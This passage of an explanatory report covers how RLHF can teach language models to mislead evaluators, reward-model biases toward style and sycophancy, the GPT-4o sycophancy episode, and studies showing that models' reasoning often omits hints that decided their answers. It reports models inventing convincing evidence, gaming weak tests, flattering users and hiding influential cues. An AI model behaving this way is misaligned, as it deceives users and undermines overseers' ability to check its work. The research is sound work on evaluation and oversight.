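| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs produced after training, although these were hardly more often correct. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 for programs. If correctness did not change at all, these figures imply that evaluators approved between 8 and 14 more wrong outputs in every 100, while the number of right outputs they approved fell by about five with the task-specific reward, rose by one with the general reward and stayed level for programs. They had therefore become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as more generous. With the task-specific reward, they misjudged more than half of the outputs.

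This does not seem to be because evaluators tried less. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. It once invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

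### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training. The critics estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage text, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it.

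With roughly the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues also found that accuracy fell slightly as the reward score rose. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them, and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, its accuracy was barely better than guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

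Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. But their own evaluators had three minutes with each passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

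The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training leaves accuracy unchanged while making errors more convincing. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not show that the repaired training avoids persuasive errors. As in the example of the 100 answers, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to spot. To test for this, somebody would have to compare how often evaluators accept wrong answers from before and after the repaired training.

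The programming result has held up better. The software also cut off about a third of the coding problems, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, that result came from rewarding programs for passing two easy tests, not from human ratings. Wen's experiments are therefore good evidence that training against a weak check can produce errors that get past people who rely on similar checks, but poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training does so.

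### Length, lists and a pleasant tone

If training rewards whatever raters like, it also rewards the styles they like. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's website for comparing AI answers, warns that people may favour answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or full of emojis even when the information is no better. The site's builders also suspect that people rate answers more favourably when they arrive quickly.

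*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were on average only about three words longer than those they rejected, and slightly more positive in tone. A reward model may still come to rely on length when other signals are weak. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped.

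*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' preferences with those of the models trained on their choices. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. These figures do not isolate the effect of style, because a well-organised answer may also have better content.

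To separate the two, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority human judgement 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and tended to score the jargon-filled or vague version too highly. They agreed with people much more on lists, which people also liked.

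The bias therefore comes partly from people and partly from how the reward model imitates them. A vague answer may score well because vague answers happened to share other qualities with the answers people chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training reward models on extra pairs that marked the vague, wordy or otherwise exaggerated answer as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

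### Agreeing with the user

Language models can also earn approval by telling users what they already believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and others (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people chose the more flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Obvious praise for an "insightful question" may put raters off in a way that quiet agreement does not.

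Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models score agreement with users on factual questions. Each prompt included a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and scored the corrections higher on most of the rest.

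The researchers then used the scores for best-of-N selection. As their theory predicts, choosing from more candidates produced more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on prompts where correction scored higher. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

They also suspect, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. If they are right, users' ratings of their own chats would be a particularly risky source of training data.

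OpenAI used such ratings to train an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

Several changes may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A modest change in the weights of such signals can reverse which behavior training rewards. Suppose that correcting a user scores one point higher than agreeing on the main signal but two points lower on user approval. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, correcting scores 0.4 points higher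 overall. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests it used to decide on the release checked for sycophancy. The user trial was also a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

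OpenAI's account is an early explanation of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is still useful evidence because it happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users rather than in a small research model.

### Changing what training rewards

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release even if user trials went well, to give more weight to expert testers, and to sometimes have volunteers try new models before release. OpenAI had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change the training itself and the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. These were plans, so they are not evidence that later models became less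 sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced it. But the developer must know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement, even when it is only implied. Training might also teach a model to agree in ways that the detector misses.

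Where someone can check answers independently, developers can reward correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues tried this with the same language models. Programs had to pass every test for a problem instead of the two easiest, and answers about the passages had to match those already established by people without a time limit. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often than after training on the weaker rewards. For much of what people ask chatbots, no one has written tests or established the right answers.

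## Judging a model's account of its own reasoning

If a chatbot recommends a hotel "because it is near the station", a user can check the hotel's location on a map. But she can't see the process that produced the answer, so she can't check whether the location was the reason for the recommendation.

Readers can search a legal database to find out whether a court case is invented, but they seldom know or can look up anything that would contradict a false claim about how a model reached an answer. They can only compare the claim with their own idea of how a sensible person would have reached the same answer. Language models learn to write from text in which people explain themselves, so their explanations tend to fit what readers expect. Readers may then feel that they know how the model works, much as people feel they know how a lock works until someone asks them to explain it.

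### A hidden cue in a number puzzle

Suppose a user asks a language model for the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 4. The model answers 8 and explains that each number is double the last. In a new chat, she asks the same question but adds that a professor thinks the answer is 7. The model now answers 7 and explains that the gaps between the numbers grow by one each time. The arithmetic is correct, and someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to object to it. But the explanation doesn't mention the professor's opinion, which is the only thing that differed between the two chats.

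A single changed answer could be chance, because models often give different answers to the same question. A researcher would therefore repeat both versions many times. Suppose the model answers "7" in 10 of 100 chats without the professor and in 70 of 100 with him. Then about 60 of those 70 answers depended on his opinion. If none of the 70 explanations mentions him, about 60 of them leave out something that decided the answer, though nobody can tell which 60.

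Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention it.

*CRoS* (2026) gives a more recent example with a real number sequence. Seven models correctly answered 1, but all of them switched to 0 when a hint pointed to it. In another problem, invented metadata supplied a wrong answer, and one response included the sentence "Let's recalculate to match the expected answer." The model was clearly working backward from an answer it already had. Most explanations don't show this so openly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

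### How often models leave out the cue

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young used the same six kinds of hint with 12 reasoning models, including a version of R1, on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning traces mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

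Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Expert opinions and the model's earlier answers are much more common in ordinary chats than stolen answer keys, so the average acknowledgment rate may be higher than the rate in everyday use.

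Young's figure for R1 was 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the criteria for an acknowledgement were probably looser. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much such criteria matter. For hints that cited a professor, a method based partly on keywords counted 883 cases as acknowledged that a language model judge did not, while the judge counted only 2 that the keyword method did not. One model ranked first by the keyword method and seventh by the judge. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation must show that the hint affected the answer or only mention the hint. Percentages from studies with different criteria can't be compared directly.

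Which text the reader sees also matters. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress in their answers what they recognised in their reasoning. But a final answer usually leaves out most of the trace, so the gap doesn't show that models single out the hint for removal.

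Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found a similar gap with medical questions. They added one misleading sentence to each question. It either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave made-up clinical evidence for that option. They checked whether models mentioned the sentence on 1,153 questions. The two open models left it out of at most 19% of their traces, but they and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 often left it out of their final responses. The last column is the product of the two before it.

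| Model and misleading sentence | Responses that didn't mention it | Share of those that gave the planted answer | Share of all responses that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, bare assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| OSS-120B, bare assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, bare assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| R1-14B, made-up evidence | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| OSS-120B, made-up evidence | 54% | 15% | 8% |
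| GPT-5.4, made-up evidence | 52% | 2% | 1% |

When the question simply asserted the planted answer, more than half of each model's responses gave that answer without mentioning where it came from, though a few would have given it anyway. Such responses were rare when the question included made-up evidence instead. A likely reason is that a false clinical finding can serve as a reason in the explanation, while an assertion in the question sounds like a poor reason for a diagnosis. A doctor who reads the response can check the false finding, but after a bare assertion she sees only a medical argument built around the planted answer.

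A user may not know about a cue that appears in the results of a tool, such as a search that a model runs, because people often don't read those results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared these cues with cues in the user's message. For all 15 models, the rate of following a cue without mentioning it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool.

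Readers can't judge an explanation by its length either. Chen and colleagues found that explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer. But when *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared pairs of responses from the same model, the one that left out the hint was shorter in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

### Incomplete or false?

No short text can list everything that affected a model's answer, so an explanation that leaves out a cue may still be partly true. In the number puzzle, the professor's opinion might have led the model to look for a pattern that gives 7, and the growing gaps might be the pattern it found. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that tests with hidden hints often wrongly classify such incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

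To test this, they took explanations from small models that had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced each explanation with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the explanation had contributed to the answer in those cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad similarly found that reasoning text carried the influence of a planted sentence it never mentioned. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had silently adopted the planted answer, cut each one off at various points, and gave the first part to the model with a clean version of the question. With traces based on made-up evidence, the chance of the planted answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through. With bare assertions, it did so nearly three quarters of the way through.

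Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model's other explanations were incomplete, not unfaithful. But if each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16). A user who read only one explanation would then usually miss the hint. For hints in metadata, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

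Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The explanation is fine if she wants to learn a pattern that leads to 7, but if she wants to know whether the model would have said 7 without the professor, an incomplete explanation misleads her as much as a false one.

### Predicting what a model will do next

An explanation that names what decided an answer should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers, mostly students who used language models often. In one trial, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants had to predict what it would answer if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. They predicted first without an explanation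 and then with one.

GPT-4's explanation was that the objects have different purposes, shapes and weights, and that bowling would damage the Oscars. This sounds reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether the answer depended on the objects' shape and weight, which are different in the follow-up question, or on their purpose, which is the same.

With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 "confident". Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. There were 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the predictions are independent. The gain in accuracy could therefore easily be chance, but the rise in confidence is less likely to be.

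Participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, but the explanations may not have caused all of the rise in confidence. The phase with explanations always came second, apparently with the same questions, and Hong and Roth describe no control group that saw the questions twice without explanations. Participants may have grown more confident with practice.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and report larger gains. These judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. In one typical comparison, a judge's overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9% when it saw explanations. But the share of questions it guessed on also rose, from 76.8% to 91.9%, while the accuracy of those guesses rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. The higher guessing rate alone would account for about 13 of the 15 points. The explanations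 may still have helped with questions the judge had previously declined, which were probably harder, but the overall gain reflects both more accurate and more frequent guesses.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide better evidence that explanations carry some information. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

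Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The predictors reading the explanations were language models, not people.

Mayne and colleagues then tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This other model had no access to the first model's internal workings, but its explanations still produced most of the gain. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 points in all five model families.

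The small advantage counts against the view that models have no access to how they reach their answers. But without this comparison, the full 35.9% would have looked like self-knowledge. Part of the gain from other models' explanations may reflect shared reasoning, since the models learn from similar text.

All five predictors were wrong for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have seemed reasonable to anyone who saw only the first answer.

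### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it for an explanation, but they can still mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. One common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of such networks with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for a picture of a bird should be completely different from the trained network's. Some methods of making the maps did produce a different one, but others still showed a neat outline of the bird. Those methods were mostly picking up edges in the picture, and a researcher who saw only the trained network's map could easily have concluded that the network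 recognised birds by their shape.

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a similar problem with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). To find out what a unit in a language model responds to, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Individual units in BERT seemed to represent one simple idea when the sentences came from one collection of text, but a different idea when they came from another. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the sentences that activate a unit most can share a theme even if the unit responds to something much more complicated.

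Newer methods have not removed the problem. A sparse autoencoder separates a language model's internal activity into many patterns, and a second language model can then describe what each pattern responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied this method to untrained models with random weights. The patterns scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a pattern that responds only to the word "bank" can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned.

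The remedy is to apply the same method where there is nothing to find, such as in a random model. Suppose a researcher can give sensible descriptions of 80% of the patterns in a trained model. If she can do this for only 10% of the patterns in a random model, she has good evidence that training produced most of the patterns she described in the trained one. If she can do it for 75%, her descriptions are almost no evidence of what the trained model learned, however convincing each one is.

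The same reasoning applies to a model's explanations of itself. Mayne and colleagues used another model's explanations to measure how much a reader gains when the explainer had no access to the process being explained. Hong and Roth could have given some participants explanations of this kind. If these had raised confidence just as much, the increase would not have been evidence that people had learned anything specific about GPT-4.

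If an interpretation method gives equally good results on a trained network and a random one, those results are no evidence of learning. Better results on the trained network don't prove that the interpretation is right, because the method may find more patterns there and still describe many of them wrongly. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a network with nothing to find, since even a random network contains information about its input.

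### Acting on an explanation that may be unfaithful

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026), a position paper, argues that models' explanations of themselves are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but can still help people make decisions. It attributes the plausibility partly to training that rewards coherent, helpful answers. The paper questions the faithfulness because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without a record of how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

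They also criticise the usual tests of faithfulness. A model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because someone removed a comma, so a changed answer doesn't always show that the researcher's edit mattered in the way she intended. These problems are good reasons to repeat tests and include controls, but they don't account for shifts as large as those in the medical experiment.

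Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three uses for models' explanations. A model could put the results of more technical methods into plain language, give a decision-maker arguments to evaluate, or help a group consider several points of view. For instance, it could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but also that people should treat explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. These claims are in tension, but both can be right if they apply to different decisions. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's low sodium suggests a particular disease, the doctor can check the blood test and what is known about the disease. If both support the diagnosis, it doesn't matter whether the sodium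 level influenced the model. But suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and its explanation is the applicant's low income. If the real reason was her postcode, she could find a better-paid job and still be rejected. She needs a faithful explanation, or someone at the bank who can run the application again with a higher income.

Even an unfaithful explanation can help someone looking for signs of trouble. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a language model to look for medical answers that a misleading sentence had changed. Given an open model's full trace and guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From final responses, it caught at most 32% at the same false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 2.4 with the trace and at most 1.2 with the response. Companies usually withhold the full traces of the most capable models, so outside checkers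 often have only the response.

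## How to evaluate generated text without relying on how sensible it sounds

Suppose a law firm has a language model write 1,000 short summaries of court decisions and wants to know how many are right before its lawyers use them. If reviewers read the summaries and pass the ones that seem right, they will pass most of the wrong ones too, because a wrong summary usually reads as well as a right one. The firm can reduce this problem by preparing the reviewers, testing them while they work, and checking some summaries against the decisions.

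### Writing down an answer first

A reviewer checking a generated summary of a court decision should first list what the summary has to get right, such as who won, on what ground, and what the court ordered. She should then read the decision and note her own answers before opening the summary. This stops her from adjusting her standards to suit the summary and guards against hindsight bias. If she first reads in the summary that the tenant won because the landlord's notice was late, she may feel that she would have said so herself.

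In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduces over-reliance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

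| Condition | Copied the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to copy a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy didn't change. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, which cancelled most of the benefit. If we treat these as hit rates, d′, which measures how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing may therefore have improved this ability as well as making people less inclined to accept suggestions. But answering before seeing the AI's suggestion worked no better than waiting for it or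 clicking to see it, so the benefit may have come from the pause.

Results from newer tests differ on how much the order matters. *Judge first, then ask*, a training module that summarises recent research, describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues with 150 people. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right. The module also describes a reanalysis of ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Having the person and the model answer independently, and getting a third opinion when they disagreed, was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's advice. Here, though, the gain came from questions the model got right, and the method let through more of the model's errors. The reanalysis has not yet been peer-reviewed, and the third opinion may explain part of the gain.

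*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from having doctors answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis. In a trial with 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored nearly 90% by itself, so seeing its answers early carried little risk. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

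These experiments mostly measured how good people's final decisions were. An evaluator has another reason to answer first, because the output must not influence her judgement of it. She should also keep her answer out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway.

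Her own answer may be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a visual puzzle experiment in which each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that people would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. A confident reviewer may therefore reject a correct summary. When she and the summary disagree, she should go back to the decision instead of trusting either.

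### Splitting the text into claims

"The Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that the tenant could stay because the landlord's notice was late" contains at least four claims, about the court, the year, the outcome and the reason. A reviewer who reads it as one sentence may miss a wrong year that fits the context, just as people asked how many animals Moses took onto the ark miss that it was Noah. Telling her to be careful may not help much. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) cites experiments in which people still missed the wrong name after a warning that questions might contain errors. Asking separately who took the animals onto the ark makes the reader look for the name.

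Splitting a text into separate claims also makes each check easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Looking up a year takes seconds, while judging a whole summary can mean rereading the decision it summarizes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives more direct but mixed evidence from 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. A form of help called "top-2 assistance" raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People who instead answered smaller sub-questions, without seeing the AI's answers, showed no such sign of over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than people without help. Splitting a question may therefore protect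 people from the AI's influence without helping them answer it more accurately.

A text can also be misleading even if every claim in it is true. A summary might describe a ruling correctly but leave out that a higher court overturned it. Someone checking the invented "Varghese" opinion one sentence at a time could have missed that its plaintiff changed partway through. Reviewers should therefore also check whether the claims fit together, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether anything important is missing.

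### Planting errors

The firm can test its reviewers by mixing summaries it already knows to be right or wrong with the new ones. The hit rate, H, is the share of the known right summaries that reviewers pass, and the false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of the known wrong ones that they pass. The firm can tell reviewers that some summaries are planted, as long as they can't identify them. If the warning makes reviewers stricter, they will be stricter with all the summaries, so H and F will still describe how they judged the new ones.

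Reversing some claims tests whether reviewers are judging by plausibility. If they pass "the court upheld the dismissal" as often as "the court overturned the dismissal" for the same case, their approval doesn't indicate who won. Adding empty sentences tests whether reviewers notice a lack of content. A reviewer who passes "the court weighed the competing interests in light of the relevant principles" has not noticed that it could describe almost any decision.

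The firm should report results for empty text separately and calculate F from realistic errors only. If the model rarely writes empty summaries, how often reviewers pass them is a poor guide to how often they pass the model's usual mistakes. The firm also has to keep a list of everything it planted, so that no lawyer later relies on a planted error.

### Correcting the pass rate

Let p be the share of the model's summaries that are right, and q the share that reviewers pass. Reviewers pass a fraction H of the right summaries and a fraction F of the wrong ones, so:

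q = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose reviewers pass 85% of the 1,000 summaries, and the planted items give H = 0.95 and F = 0.60. Then p = 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71, so about 714 summaries are right and 286 are wrong. The reviewers passed about 679 of the right ones and 171 of the wrong ones, so about one in five of the summaries they approved is wrong.

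If H equals F, the reviewers pass right and wrong summaries equally often, so q is the same whatever p is, and the formula divides zero by zero. An 85% pass rate could then come from a model that is always right or from one that is always wrong.

The correction works only if the planted errors are as convincing as the model's real ones. Suppose reviewers would pass 60% of the real errors, but the firm plants cruder ones, such as a decision from the wrong country, and reviewers pass only 30% of those. The firm would overestimate how good the summaries are. If it planted errors subtler than the real ones, it would underestimate how good they are.

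| F measured with planted errors | Estimated share right |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (too easy) | 85% |
| 0.60 (as convincing as real errors) | 71% |
| 0.75 (too subtle) | 50% |

The model's own past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors. Palod and colleagues similarly used wrong answers that DeepSeek R1 had given to exam questions. It is better to check a random sample of summaries in full and keep every error than to use a file of mistakes that lawyers happened to notice, which will contain too many obvious ones. The firm should also collect new errors whenever it changes models, since further training may have removed the obvious ones. The summaries known to be right should be typical too, because unusually clear ones will make H too high.

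### Sampling error in the estimate

The estimate also depends on how many items the firm used. For independent judgements, the standard error of p is approximately:

√[Var(q) + p²Var(H) + (1 − p)²Var(F)]/(H − F)

Here Var is the sampling variance of each share, s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share and n is the number of items used to calculate it. With 1,000 new summaries, 100 planted right ones and 100 planted wrong ones, the standard error is about 0.07. The 95% interval for p runs from about 0.58 to 0.85, even though the interval for the pass rate is only about two percentage points either way.

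Reviewing more new summaries barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.06 with 10,000 of them. Using 400 planted items of each kind would reduce it to about 0.04. The real uncertainty is larger if several reviewers share the work and some are much more lenient than others.

Dividing by H − F makes the estimate very unstable when reviewers can hardly tell correct items from incorrect ones. When Palod's participants saw only the AI's answers, H was about 0.60 and F about 0.54. With reviewers like these and the same numbers of items, the standard error would be around 0.6, so p could be almost anything. An estimate below 0 or above 1 is a sign of sampling error or planted items that don't resemble the real ones.

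The firm could instead fully check 100 randomly chosen summaries against the decisions. If 71% were right, the standard error would be about 0.045, smaller than the formula gives with 200 planted items. A full check of a random sample is therefore better when the firm is able to do one. Planted items are more useful when the firm can reuse them with new batches or reviewers, or when it wants to know how reliable the reviewers' approval is.

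### Hiding the source

Reviewers may judge a text more harshly or more kindly if they know who or what produced it. They may also go easier on a summary they helped write, as people seem to have done with their own arguments in Trouche's experiment. In the trial with doctors, Everett and colleagues hid whether each answer came from a clinician or the AI. Two doctors graded each case and discussed scores that differed by more than two points out of 19. Their scores agreed very closely.

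Blind reviewers can still be unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Someone can exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and advertising any that are accepted. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance that at least one is accepted.

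A text's style may also reveal its source, so the firm should remove obvious clues such as formatting. But hiding the source removes useful information, because a source's record is good evidence of how far to trust it. Reviewers should judge the summaries without knowing the source, and the firm can consider the model's record afterwards when deciding how much checking to do.

### Arguing the other side

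Someone who has just thought of reasons why a summary is right can try arguing that it is wrong. This should help if Koehler's account is right, because people who explain a claim rarely consider that it might be false.

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on both sides of the question. People usually found the study that suited their own view more convincing. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little to change this, but asking whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction largely removed the bias. In 1995, Hirt and Markman found that the alternative people consider need not be the exact opposite. Explaining a second possible outcome reduced the effect of explaining the first, as long as the second was plausible.

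Thinking of too many counterarguments can backfire. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker. Participants learned who had won a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, then listed ways it could have gone differently. Listing a few reduced hindsight bias, while listing many increased it. People seem to have taken the difficulty of finding more as a sign that the result had been inevitable.

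A different team found the same thing with professional market analysts. Thinking of two ways a company's plan might fail made their forecasts less optimistic, but having to think of twelve did not. A twelfth objection is hard to find whether a plan is good or bad, so the difficulty is poor evidence that the plan is good.

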